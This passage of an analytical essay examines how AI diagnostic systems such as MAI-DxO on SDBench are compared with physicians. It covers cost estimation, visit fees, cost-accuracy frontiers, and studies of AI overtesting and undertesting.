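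The choice of generalists affects the comparison more than the chat window does. The opening summary for the 63-year-old woman already mentions thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels, so she must have had a scan. A primary care doctor who received that scan report would normally refer her to a specialist. In SDBench, the doctor has to continue the case alone, including a biopsy and genetic tests that generalists rarely order.

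Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it's unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master such a range of cases, and they ask whether evaluators should compare AI systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. They also defend the comparison with generalists, arguing that remote or poorly funded places may have no specialist to call.

That defense is reasonable for a clinic with one doctor, but the comparison would then need a different set of patients. A rural generalist mostly sees common illnesses, whereas the journal's editors choose cases for their difficulty and teaching value. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the lead on those was 33 points instead of 47. According to DoNews, the doctors in the study came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine, so emergency physicians might have narrowed the lead further. In Brodeur and colleagues'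 study, attending physicians came much closer to o1 on emergency patients, though they read records that others had compiled and could list several diagnoses.

A hospital team is harder to use as a comparison on these cases. The team that treated the patient would score 100%, because the judge uses its final diagnosis as the answer key. Evaluators would need a new team that had never heard of the case, and would have to let its members consult one another for as long as they liked. Such a study would be expensive, but it would answer the question that matters to a large hospital, which is whether an AI system would find anything its specialists miss.

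Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested an early program on 19 case conferences from the same Massachusetts General Hospital series that SDBench uses. They judged its diagnoses to be similar in quality to those of the hospital's clinicians. INTERNIST-1 received the findings without having to ask a gatekeeper for them, and 19 cases is a very small sample. Still, matching the doctors who looked after the patient is a harder standard than beating a generalist who has 12 minutes and no books.

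Evaluators could get closer to that standard today, with little extra work, by using the same judge to score the experts' diagnoses from the conferences. In many conferences, an expert reasons through the case and commits to a diagnosis before hearing the answer. The experts worked from a full written case, so a fair comparison would use an AI system that also received the full case.

### Testing the physician and the program together

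SDBench compares a program working alone with a physician working alone. If the program is meant to advise doctors, neither score shows how well the two would do together.

Suppose that a physician is right in 36% of cases and a system in 83%, and that their errors are independent. Among 100 cases, both are right in about 30, only the system is right in 53, only the physician is right in 6, and both are wrong in 11. A physician who always recognized the better answer would reach 89%. One who accepted the system's diagnosis in 60% of the disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, would reach only 64%, which is much better than 36% but far below the system's 83%. Real errors are not independent, since some cases are hard for everyone, but the result would still depend on how well the physician can tell good advice from bad, which SDBench doesn't measure.

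The loss can be large, as it was for members of the public who used chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment. It may be smaller for physicians, who should be much better at describing a case and judging a suggestion.

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, diagnostic programs that doctors could buy at the time. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered the findings from each case using the vocabulary that each program's developer provided, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also listed their own diagnoses for each case. No program did best on every measure.

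This design is good for comparing programs because all four were tested on the same patients. The experts' lists also let the researchers judge a whole differential diagnosis, whereas SDBench scores only one final answer. Using several measures helped too, because if the ranking changes with the measure, a buyer has to decide which kind of mistake matters most before choosing a program. But the study compared only lists of diagnoses, and a doctor might ignore a good suggestion or follow a bad one. The scores also depended on how somebody translated the case into the program's vocabulary, just as o3's score depends on the instructions it is given.

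In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) had 67 internists, 35 family physicians and six other physicians diagnose written cases with help from a diagnostic program. The cases came in three sets of eight, grouped by difficulty and by how likely the program was to produce good information. This grouping makes it possible to study when advice helps, which an average over all cases would not show. A program can't add much when the doctor would have solved the case anyway, and it can do harm when its suggestions are poor.

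Another weakness of testing the same doctors before and after they use a program is that some would have improved without it, just from a second look at the case. A control group that gets the same extra time and the usual references can separate this effect from the program's. The jump from 22% to 36% on SDBench shows how much ordinary references can contribute.

A useful experiment on MAI-DxO would randomly assign physicians to diagnose the same simulated cases with either references alone or references and the system's advice, and would also score the system alone. Comparing the two groups would show whether the advice improves physicians' diagnoses and how it changes the cost of testing. Comparing the assisted physicians with the system alone would show how much of the system's accuracy is lost when physicians make the final decision. If the assisted physicians scored well below the system,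 its developers would do better to improve how it explains its reasoning than to raise its accuracy by a few more points.

Simulated cases provide limited evidence, because earlier diagnostic programs often did well on old or invented cases and less well once clinics used them. Google has begun testing AI and physicians together with real patients. DoNews describes a feasibility study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which 98 patients chatted with AMIE from home and then saw a doctor, who could read the conversation or a summary of it beforehand. A physician supervised every chat in real time. AMIE took the history, and the doctor did the examination and made the decisions. Evaluating this arrangement would require comparing these visits with visits to doctors who had no transcript to read.

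## Putting a price on the work-up

MAI-DxO's budget version spent an average of $2,241 per case in 2026. A program calculated that figure by assigning a price to each visit and test order and adding them up, and no hospital billed it. Different prices would change the total and might change which diagnostician looks cheaper.

### From an order to a total

In a 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues use a language model to match each test order to its CPT codes (Current Procedural Terminology, the codes that US doctors and hospitals use for billing). One of their examples, a chest CT with contrast, has the code 71260. Some orders need several codes. A biopsy, for instance, can have one for taking the tissue and another for examining it. The estimator looks up each code in a price table that a large US health system published in 2023 and adds the price to the total. Questions and physical examinations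 count as part of a physician visit, which costs a flat $300.

The estimator matched more than 98% of orders to a relevant code, and a language model estimated a price for the rest. Physicians averaged 7.2 tests per case, so up to about one case in seven could include such an estimate. These orders were probably for unusual tests, which tend to be expensive, so they may account for more than 2% of the spending. Nori and colleagues call their totals first-order approximations, useful mainly for comparing diagnosticians under the same rules.

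The total doesn't include the cost of running the AI, although *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) describes it as if it did. Running MAI-DxO with o3 cost about 15 cents per case in the preprint. The orchestrator's reduction of about $3,000 in GPT-5's total comes from the work-up.

### One scan, several prices

A US hospital has many prices for the same scan. The hospital sets a list price, which few patients or insurers pay in full. Each insurer negotiates its own rate, and patients without insurance may get a cash price. Volunteers for DoltHub (2023), a database company, collect the price files that hospitals publish, and its database labels each rate as list, negotiated, cash, minimum or maximum. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays rates that the government sets.

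None of these prices is what the scan costs the hospital in staff, supplies and machine time. Researchers often estimate that cost by multiplying the list price by the hospital's cost-to-charge ratio (its costs divided by its charges). HCUP publishes these ratios for individual US hospitals in its *Cost-to-Charge Ratios for Emergency Department Files*.

SDBench's price table comes from a file that the health system published under the federal price transparency rule. In the main text of the preprint, Nori and colleagues don't specify which kind of price they took from it. The choice could change a ranking. If one diagnostician orders an MRI, another orders ten blood panels, and both reach the right diagnosis, the kind of price used could determine which work-up costs less.

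| Kind of price | One MRI | One blood panel | Ten blood panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $3,000 | $250 | $2,500 |
| Negotiated rate | $1,200 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Medicare rate | $350 | $40 | $400 |
| Hospital's own cost | $300 | $15 | $150 |

The blood panels are cheaper than the MRI at three of the four prices, but the MRI is cheaper at the Medicare rate because Medicare discounts it more than the panels. A single cost-to-charge ratio for a whole hospital can't reveal a reversal like this one. It lowers every price by the same percentage, even if the hospital marks up scans far more than blood tests, so the cheaper set of tests stays cheaper.

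Some of SDBench's cost rankings are less sensitive to the price table than others. MAI-DxO's budget version cost less than half as much as the physicians with references, so that order would reverse only if new prices made the physicians' choice of tests much cheaper relative to MAI-DxO's. The version without a budget cost only slightly more than the physicians, and a different price table could easily reverse that order.

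Hospital prices can also omit part of the bill. UC San Diego Health's *Price Transparency* page states that its estimates exclude the fees of physicians, radiologists, anesthesiologists and pathologists. If SDBench's table also omits these fees, it makes scans and biopsies, which a specialist has to interpret, look too cheap compared with automated blood tests.

This is an old problem in research on medical costs. Visscher, Naessens and colleagues (2017) observe in *Developing a standardized healthcare cost data warehouse* that many researchers seem to build a cost dataset for a single study and don't always explain clearly how, which makes the results hard to interpret. SDBench can do better because, under its instructions, costing is a separate step after the diagnostic evaluation. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft has also decided to release the cost-estimating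 algorithm to researchers. Anyone with the transcripts could then price the same orders at list, negotiated and Medicare rates and see which rankings stay the same.

Repricing old transcripts works well for a system that had no price information, but less well for MAI-DxO's budget version, which can cancel a test based on its cost. If the MRI had been cheaper, that version might have kept an order it canceled, so evaluators would need to run it again with the new prices.

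### What the visit fee rewards

SDBench charges $300 per visit, however many questions the diagnostician asks. Ordering a test ends the visit, so even a single question after a test result starts another visit and costs another $300, almost as much as a typical test. The physicians in the preprint spent $2,963 per case on average, and subtracting one visit leaves at most about $370 for each of their 7.2 tests.

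Suppose one diagnostician asks 25 questions and then orders all the tests. Another asks five questions, orders a blood count, asks one more question because of the result, and then orders a scan. The estimator charges the first $300 for conversation and the second $600, even though the second asked only six questions. A sequential work-up is meant to let each result guide the next question, and on a hospital ward a doctor can usually return to the bedside without a new fee.

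The fee can influence only systems that take cost into account or that developers adjust to get better scores. It changed the plain models' total costs but not their behavior, because their instructions didn't mention cost. MAI-DxO's Dr. Stewardship, by contrast, has a reason to prefer questions to paid tests. In the work-up printed in the preprint, its panel asked at least 15 questions, while the physicians averaged 6.6 per case. One transcript can't establish a pattern, but a system that asks many questions before ordering any tests will do well under this rule.

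The $300 visit fee also complicates comparisons between price tables, because it stays the same when test prices fall. Suppose that MAI-DxO without a budget averaged two visits per case and the physicians averaged four. Their bills of $5,431 and $4,725 would then include $600 and $1,200 in visit fees. If all the tests cost 40% as much, the totals would be about $2,530 for MAI-DxO and $2,610 for the physicians, making the AI slightly cheaper.

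Charging for time would price short conversations more fairly. At $300 for 20 minutes and one minute per question, five questions cost $75 and 25 cost $375. This wouldn't change the large gaps in SDBench, but the $300 difference matters when the whole work-up costs $1,303, as it does in MAI-DxO's cheapest 2026 setting.

An evaluator would then have to decide whose time to count. If a program interviews the patient on its own, it uses the patient's time but hardly any clinician time, so a $300 physician fee is too high. If a physician watches every conversation in real time, as in the AMIE study in Boston, the program saves no physician time during the interview. Recording patient and clinician minutes separately would let each clinic apply its own prices. It would also show when an interview ran longer than a sick person could tolerate, which tests with the gatekeeper can't show because the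 gatekeeper doesn't tire.

### The cost of one more correct diagnosis

*Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026) reports the cost and accuracy of three settings of MAI-DxO with GPT-5 on the 304 journal cases. All three are on the cost–accuracy frontier. GPT-5 alone and the physicians are not, because even the cheapest setting cost less and was more accurate than either.

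| MAI-DxO setting | Correct | Cost per case | Average cost per correct diagnosis | Cost per extra correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight budget | 79.6% | $1,303 | $1,640 | – |
| Looser budget | 80.9% | $2,241 | $2,770 | $72,000 |
| No budget | 83.2% | $5,431 | $6,530 | $139,000 |

The last column divides the extra cost of each setting by the extra accuracy it brings over the row above. For the looser budget, this is

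(2,241 − 1,303) / (0.809 − 0.796) = 938 / 0.013 ≈ $72,000

The two cost columns differ so much because most cases are solved at every setting. Removing the budget raises the bill for every patient, including the roughly four in five whom the cheaper setting already diagnoses correctly, but adds a correct diagnosis for only about one in 43. The average of $6,530 spreads this cost over all correct diagnoses, so it doesn't show how few of them the last few thousand dollars add.

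Average cost per correct diagnosis also favors systems that do little or no testing. MAI-DxO has an "instant answer" mode that diagnoses from the opening sentences alone. Suppose such a system is right in 20% of cases and its only cost is one $300 visit. It would cost $1,500 per correct diagnosis, less than the $1,640 of the tight-budget setting, even though it misdiagnoses four out of five patients.

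Whether $72,000 is too much depends on the disease. For scurvy, a correct diagnosis leads to a cheap cure for someone who might otherwise keep getting worse. For a disease with no treatment, the benefit is mostly that the patient knows what to expect and can stop having tests. SDBench's accuracy score counts the two diagnoses equally.

The figures are also very uncertain, because although costs clearly rise between settings, the rise in accuracy could be due to chance. On 304 cases, the system solved only four more with the looser budget than with the tight one, and another seven with no budget. Suppose the two budgets led to different verdicts on 20 cases, with the looser one giving the right verdict on 12 and the tighter one on eight. The true difference could then plausibly be anything from five fewer correct diagnoses to 13 more. With 13 more, each extra diagnosis would cost about $22,000.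 With no gain or a loss, the extra spending would have bought nothing.

A frontier can also include a system that isn't worth using. In the 2025 preprint, MAI-DxO with o3 diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at $2,396 per case with a budget, 81.9% at $4,735 without one, and 85.5% at $7,184 with several panels. No single system in the study beats the middle version on both measures. But a hospital could randomly assign 51% of its patients to the budget version and 49% to the several-panel version. That would also cost about $4,735 per case and diagnose 82.6% correctly. The difference from 81.9% is only about two cases in 304, so it doesn't prove that the middle version is worse. Still, a buyer should check for such combinations before paying for a middle setting.

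New models and different patients both change the frontier. Сизов reports that MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5, a newer model, from 72% to almost 87% on the journal cases at a slightly lower cost. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% at a similar cost with or without MAI-DxO, which also made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy or cost. The comparison seems to involve the version without a budget, so a budget might still save money in an emergency department. But the $3,000 saved per case on difficult illnesses is not a good guide to what the same system would save there.

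### Budgets, penalties and full frontiers

Evaluators can encourage a system to economize by setting a fixed budget for each case or by subtracting a penalty from its score for every dollar it spends. They can also run it at several levels of spending and report its accuracy at each one.

A fixed budget is the easiest to explain, and it suits a clinic that has an actual spending limit. MAI-DxO's budget version works this way. But patients need different amounts of testing. If one patient needs $500 of tests and another needs $3,000, a limit of $2,000 per case leaves the second patient undiagnosed, even though the two work-ups average only $1,750. The limit also gives a system no reason to save money on the first patient, since anything under $2,000 is acceptable.

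A cost penalty lets spending vary with need. The evaluator sets a dollar value for a correct diagnosis, multiplies it by the accuracy, and subtracts the cost. At $100,000 per correct diagnosis, the looser budget in the table scores highest, with 78,659 against 78,297 for the tight budget and 77,769 for no budget. The tight budget is best at $50,000, and having no budget is best at $150,000. The best option changes at about $72,000, which is the cost of each extra correct diagnosis when moving from the tight budget to the looser one, and again at about $139,000, the corresponding cost of removing the budget.

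Somebody has to choose how much a correct diagnosis is worth, as in the theory of when a test is worth ordering. Using one value for all diseases is crude, and a developer who chooses the value after seeing the results can make almost any setting on the frontier score best.

Publishing the full frontier leaves the choice to the reader. It requires more runs, but at 15 cents per case, running the diagnostician on all 304 cases costs only about $46 per setting, not counting the gatekeeper and the judge. However, a developer could try dozens of settings and publish only those that did well, partly by luck. Choosing the settings on one set of cases and reporting their results on another would prevent this.

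A frontier is the most useful of these for comparing systems, and a hospital that knows its own patients and prices can use it to make a decision. A penalty is better for training a system, because training requires a single score to improve.

### What the dollars leave out

Price is a reasonable stand-in for a test's other burdens when the choice is between a biopsy and a blood count, but often not when the tests are more alike. An MRI usually costs more than a CT scan but involves no X-rays, so a system that minimizes only dollars will favor the CT scan, which exposes the patient to radiation. That radiation matters more for a child than for a 90-year-old. A lung biopsy costs the same for both but may be much riskier for the older patient.

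SDBench's cost estimates also leave out delay. When MAI-DxO could order only one test per turn, its average bill fell by about $1,100, but a real patient would have had to wait for each result before the next test. The saving may well justify the wait for a rash that has lasted a year, but when a man has just collapsed, ordering several tests at once is often safer, even if some turn out to be unnecessary. The estimates also omit travel, the time physicians spend writing reports, and the anxiety of waiting. Nori and colleagues add that a test may not be available locally, or an insurer may refuse to authorize it.

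Leaving out these burdens can make a cheap work-up look better than it is, while leaving out the cost of wrong diagnoses can make a more expensive but accurate one look worse. Suppose that each wrong diagnosis leads to $30,000 of useless treatment and extra hospital care. The physicians with references were wrong in 63.9% of the journal cases, which would add about $19,200 per case. MAI-DxO without a budget was wrong in 16.8%, which would add about $5,000. Its total would then be about $10,500 per case, against $23,900 for the physicians, even though it spent more on the work-up. The real gap would probably be smaller, because a generalist who is unsure can refer the patient instead of treating them on a guess.

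The transcripts already contain much of the information that a dollar cost leaves out. Evaluators could count the invasive procedures and rounds of testing in each case, estimate the radiation dose, and report these alongside the cost. Readers could then see whether a system saved money by asking better questions or by making the patient wait.

### Counting minutes in the emergency department

In *ED-Copilot*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) measured the burden of testing in minutes. They built a small language model that chooses laboratory tests for emergency patients, using the records of 32,356 visits to a Boston hospital. With emergency clinicians, they sorted 68 tests into 12 groups that doctors commonly order together, and assigned each group its average completion time. The system starts with the information recorded at triage and orders one group at a time until it predicts whether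 the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care within 12 hours. In a separate task, it predicts whether the patient will spend more than 24 hours in the emergency department. It doesn't name a disease, so its accuracy can't be compared with SDBench's.

Training rewarded the system for correct predictions and penalized it for the minutes it used. One adjustable weight set how much more catching a high-risk patient counted than clearing a low-risk one, and another set the size of the time penalty.

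To predict death or intensive care, ED-Copilot used tests that took an average of 125 minutes, compared with 265 minutes for all the tests the patients had received. It caught 75.0% of the high-risk patients and correctly cleared 77.9% of the others. LightGBM, a standard statistical method given all the test results, caught 72.5% and cleared 76.9%. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so ED-Copilot's main achievement is similar accuracy with less testing. An earlier method called SM-DDPO, which was also designed to save time but chose the same tests for every patient, needed 182 minutes and was less accurate. This suggests that adapting the tests to the patient helped, although ED-Copilot also benefited from a language model trained on medical text.

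The 140 minutes saved are laboratory time, not the patient's wait. Sun and colleagues added up the times of all the groups of tests, as if the laboratory ran them one after another. Emergency departments often run tests in parallel. If three groups take 60, 60 and 90 minutes and all start together, the patient waits 90 minutes. Dropping one 60-minute group cuts the sum from 210 minutes to 150 but doesn't shorten the wait. A system that waits for each result before ordering the next group could even make the visit longer.

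The records also covered only admitted patients and included only the tests their doctors had ordered. In the main experiment, ED-Copilot could therefore choose only from tests the patient had received. Sun and colleagues then removed this restriction. If the system ordered a group of tests that the patient had never had, the time still counted towards the limit, but the system received no results. Under a tight time limit, the unrestricted version did worse than the restricted one, but it caught up as the limit increased.

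Sun and colleagues also varied the time limit for the restricted version. Predictions of a long stay reached their best accuracy after relatively few tests, while predictions of death or intensive care kept improving as longer limits allowed more tests. A limit that is long enough for one prediction can therefore be too short for another, even for the same patients in the same department.

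## Detecting unnecessary and missed tests

A cheaper or faster work-up is an improvement only if the patient didn't need the tests it left out. *Overtesting* means ordering tests whose expected benefit doesn't justify their cost and harm, and *undertesting* means leaving out tests whose expected benefit does. One work-up can contain both mistakes, and neither may be visible in its total cost. If a patient needs a $400 CT scan, a system that skips the scan and orders $400 of irrelevant blood panels spends the same amount as one that orders only the scan.

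An AI diagnostician can order too many tests and still miss information that would cost almost nothing to collect. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (adigaskell) summarizes a test of a general-purpose language model in a simulated emergency department. The model ordered more tests than an expert physician, which almost doubled the cost per session. Yet in the three complex cases, it completed only 22% of the recommended steps in talking to the patient, while human students completed 62%.

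### Why a normal result can be worth paying for

Counting normal results as wasted tests would be a mistake, because a normal result can change treatment. In the worked example from the theory of testing, 590 of 1,000 patients with a 30% pretest probability test negative. Without the test, the doctor would have treated all 1,000, so a positive result changes nothing. The entire benefit comes from the negative results, which spare 560 healthy people treatment but miss 30 people who have the disease.

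An abnormal result doesn't prove that ordering the test was sensible, because a system that orders every test will sometimes find the right disease by luck. Evaluators can judge an order fairly only by what the diagnostician knew when placing it.

### How one false alarm leads to a biopsy

The 64% chance of a false alarm in a healthy person who has 20 independent tests comes from each test's 95% chance of being normal:

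chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

If each test independently gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people, a healthy person's chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with five tests, 40% with ten, 64% with 20 and 87% with 40. Two routine orders are enough to reach 20, since a comprehensive metabolic panel contains 14 measurements and a complete blood count usually has at least eight. Some of these measurements rise and fall together, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer people and brings the 64% down, but the average for 20 tests remains one false alarm per healthy person.

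An unnecessary test can lead to several more. Suppose that 1,000 healthy people have a liver enzyme test, and 50 have a slightly high result. Their doctors repeat the test at $10 each. Half the results are still high, because some people's healthy level lies just above the laboratory's range. Those 25 people have an ultrasound at $120 each, which shows a small spot on the liver in five of them. All five have an MRI at $400 each. Four of the spots are clearly harmless, but the fifth is ambiguous, so that person has a biopsy, which costs $1,500, carries a small risk of serious bleeding, and comes back normal.

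The follow-up costs $7,000, or $7 for each person who had the original test. If the original test costs $10, the total is $17 per person. If all 20 measurements on a broad panel led to similar follow-up, the panel would add about $140 of further testing per healthy person, along with worry and occasional complications.

Unnecessary scans can also lead to unnecessary treatment. In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026), the family doctor and AI researcher Dean Ariel gives the example of an unnecessary MRI that finds a bulging spinal disc. The disc was causing no symptoms, but the patient may now get treatment for it.

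### What AI systems order when physicians order nothing

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026, Aran, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues measured how much care AI systems recommend. They had 20 general-purpose language models write a care plan for each of 200 anonymized notes from outpatient and emergency visits. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the notes came from MTSamples, a public collection. Separate language models then extracted the orders from the AI plans and the physicians' plans and priced them at 2026 Medicare rates.

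| Average per visit | AI systems | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended care | $314 | $97 |
| Diagnostic tests | $176 | $71 |
| New medications | 1.14 | 0.59 |

The AI plans cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians', and the averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. Tests account for about half of the difference. Yesil (2026), in *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*, attributes the other half, $111 per visit, to specialist referrals. Four systems built for medicine did no better than the general ones, and their plans cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the physicians'.

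Most of the extra testing came from the 133 visits (66.5% of the total) at which the physician had ordered no tests. Depending on the system, the AI added tests at 60 to 105 of these visits (45% to 79%). The usual additions were a blood count, a metabolic panel, a lipid panel, a thyroid test and hemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. For a healthy patient, this set is very close to the 20-test screen above.

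Yesil reports that mentioning cost in the prompt lowered the cost of the AI plans to 2.5 times the physicians' (roughly $243), and asking for parsimonious but safe care lowered it to 1.4 times (roughly $136). The stricter prompt removed about four-fifths of the excess over the physicians' cost, so much of the over-ordering seems to be a default that a user can change. This also supports the suspicion that o3's bill on SDBench was so high partly because its instructions never mentioned cost.

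Not all the additions were wasteful. The researchers judged that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had omitted. The stricter prompt could remove those orders too. Checking how many of them remained under that prompt would show whether it made the models more selective or simply made them order less.

### What a physician's note can and cannot prove

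The study is good evidence that AI systems order more tests than physicians write down, but weaker evidence of how much the systems overtest.

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes the models as working from the patient's presenting information. That information comes from notes written by physicians, who decide what to ask, which findings to record and how much detail to give, often with a plan already in mind. A doctor who thinks a tired patient is just short of sleep may write two lines about it, leaving out that the patient looked well and had normal blood tests last month. A model that is given only "fatigue" has a better reason to order a blood count than the doctor did. The bias can also favor the model, since a note that carefully describes the signs of one disease makes the right test for it easy to choose.

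A written plan can also be incomplete. A clinic might check hemoglobin A1c in every patient with diabetes without the doctor mentioning it, in which case $97 is too low. The figure for the AI plans may instead be too high. If a plan suggests a thyroid test "if the tiredness continues", the program extracting the orders may count this as an order, even though a patient who recovers in a week will never have the test.

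Physicians order unnecessary tests and miss necessary ones, so even a complete record of their orders would not be a gold standard, and the $217 gap is a difference between two imperfect plans. If the right care for these patients cost $130 per visit on average, the AI systems' average cost would be $184 too high and the physicians' $33 too low. The study has no patient outcomes that could be used to determine the right figure.

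The models also had to write a whole plan at once. In a sequential work-up, a system could order the blood count, see that it was normal and stop. The $314 figure is therefore not an estimate of the excess on SDBench, which may be smaller or larger. The result applies most directly to a doctor or patient who pastes a note into a chatbot and follows the advice.

### Testing restraint with matched cases

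Another study from October 2026 seems to contradict this one. Ariel, Laban and Andelman tested six commercial models on recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that patients usually don't need. According to *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות* (בליזובסקי, 2026), the researchers built 225 scenarios from 15 of the recommendations. Some scenarios described a patient who needed no intervention, and matching versions added details that made the test or treatment appropriate.

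In *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק* (גואטה, 2026), the models recommended care in 5.4% of the cases where it was unnecessary and advised against it in 0.6% of the cases where it was necessary. Reporting both rates is a strength of this design, because a model that refused every test would never overtest but would fail all the matching cases where the patient needed care.

This result probably differs from the *NEJM AI* result because the tasks were different. Each of these scenarios concerned a test or treatment on a published list of things to avoid, and the models may well have learned the list in training. An open-ended plan gives a model many more chances to add something unnecessary. A model can answer correctly that a healthy patient doesn't need an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and still end every plan with a metabolic panel.

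The 5.4% average also includes some large failures. Swan reports that the models recommended unnecessary ECGs in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and unnecessary thyroid ultrasounds in 42.8% of those about small nodules found by chance. Chatbots gave conflicting advice on identical cases, and their rates of unnecessary recommendations ranged from below 10% to 80%. A clinic therefore has to evaluate its intended model on the tests the clinic orders most.

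Most of the errors were on topics where professionals disagree. The model may not have been wrong in those cases, since some competent doctors would also have ordered the test. An evaluator could report contested items separately, so that a model doesn't lose points for taking one side of a real dispute.

The researchers also didn't examine what happens when a patient insists on a test. Ariel told Guetta's newspaper, *ynet*, that models have become better at resisting pressure when they detect a danger, but that a user can eventually persuade them. Evaluations of this kind could easily add a simulated patient who keeps asking for a colonoscopy.

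### Two rates and their denominators

The matched design gives each error its own denominator:

overtesting rate = unneeded tests ordered / all occasions when the test was not needed

undertesting rate = needed tests omitted / all occasions when the test was needed

These rates correspond to a diagnostic test's false-positive and false-negative rates, and the number of patients they affect likewise depends on the case mix. Suppose a clinic faces 1,000 decisions about a test, and the patient needs it in 100 of them. At 5.4% and 0.6%, the models would order about 49 unneeded tests and miss fewer than one needed test. That balance might be excellent for a cheap blood test that can reveal a heart attack, but poor for a colonoscopy, which can injure the bowel.

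Many studies of doctors use a different denominator. Applied Radiology's *Study Finds 1 in 13 Thyroid Ultrasounds Unnecessary, Raising Overdiagnosis Concerns* describes a Mayo Clinic analysis of more than 11,000 patients, in which 7.6% of first thyroid ultrasounds were inappropriate under clinical guidelines. This figure isn't comparable with the models' 42.8%, because it is a share of the scans that doctors ordered, while the models' figure is a share of responses about patients who shouldn't have had a scan. If doctors see 1,000 patients and scan all 100 who need it and eight of the 900 who don't, 7.4% of their scans are unnecessary, but they overtest only 0.9% of the patients who don't need a scan. Records of completed scans also omit patients who needed a scan but never got one.

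*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares language models with physicians on advice about self-care, clinic visits, and tests or referrals. It reports unnecessary escalation, which it calls "overburden", separately from "harm". Physicians had low rates of both, while most models had higher rates of overburden. This agrees with the *NEJM AI* result, on a task where the models did about as well as clinicians on the baseline cases. The harm measure combines care wrongly given with care wrongly withheld, so it would have to be split to give an undertesting rate.

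### Deciding which orders were unnecessary

To measure the rates of unnecessary and missed tests, evaluators must decide which tests each patient needed. They can use published guidelines and lists, ask a panel of experts, or check whether a test's result could have changed the decision.

| Basis for the label | How to find unnecessary tests | How to find missed tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
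| Guidelines and lists | Match orders against tests to avoid | Match omissions against tests the guidelines require | Covers few situations |
| Blinded expert panel | Experts judge each order without seeing its result or its source | Experts list the tests they would want before seeing the system's orders | Slow, and experts disagree |
| Effect on the decision | Vary the result and see whether the treatment changes | Supply an omitted result and see whether the treatment changes | Depends on whose reasoning the evaluator uses |

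A list is the cheapest option. It gives the same label every time, and the Mayo researchers could apply guidelines to thousands of patients by using a language-processing program to read the records. Some evidence also suggests that lists measure clinical skill. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) reports on a study of 7,089 general internists and 25 low-value services. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a test of medical knowledge were less likely to receive any of these services. Differences between the patients or other factors could explain this association, but the list probably measures more than taste.

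However, the Choosing Wisely lists were designed to start conversations between doctors and patients, not to serve as answer keys. HNFS's *History of Choosing Wisely* says that more than 80 specialty societies contributed over 500 recommendations between 2012 and 2023, and that the campaign's website no longer maintains them. HNFS also warns against basing insurance coverage on them. The recommendations offer little guidance on unusual patients. For example, no list is likely to cover testing the copper level of someone with a gastric bypass and weak legs, which is the kind of test SDBench's cases require.

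A panel can judge any order, but its judgment depends on how much its members know. In *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025), experts reviewed 461 virtual urgent care visits and rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of them and the treating physicians' in 67.1%. The experts knew which recommendations came from the AI, and they worked from records, where a thorough plan tends to look like a good one.

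A trial at two clinics in Nigeria suggests that this second problem is serious. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* had health workers draft care plans and revise them after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read a subset of the notes rated the revised plans more favorably. But physicians at the clinics, who saw the same patients without knowing which plan was which, found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests helped explain why. The model's advice removed some malaria tests that would have been negative, but it added negative tests for urinary infection and anemia and did not significantly increase detection of these conditions. A panel that only reads notes may therefore be too generous to AI systems, and labels are better based on examining the patient.

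The remaining method follows most directly from decision theory, in which a test has value only if some result would change what the doctor does. Simulations make this fairly easy to check. The evaluator pauses a case when the system orders a test, then runs the rest of the case twice, once with a normal result and once with an abnormal one. If the final treatment is the same both times, the test had no effect. The evaluator has to follow the case to its end because a blood test that doesn't change the treatment directly can still lead to a scan that does.

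This check is unreliable if it depends on the system's own reasoning. A system that never abandons its first diagnosis will ignore every result, so all its tests will look useless even though the fault is in how it uses the results. If a system overreacts to small abnormalities, pointless tests will look decisive. Evaluators could avoid this by having physicians state, before they see any result, what they would do after each possible one. Evaluators could use this method for a sample of orders and the automatic check for the rest.

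The same method can find missed tests. After the system gives its diagnosis, the evaluator supplies the result of a test the system didn't order and asks whether it would change its answer. Ling's experiment, in which one missing fact often corrected a wrong diagnosis, worked similarly. A missed test counts as undertesting only if ordering it was reasonable beforehand, so the evaluator should choose the test without looking at its result.

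For a simulation like SDBench, the check on decisions is the best of these methods, because it covers any test and takes account of the individual patient. Lists are more useful for routine care, where a few common tests account for much of the waste.

### When a cost penalty rewards stopping early

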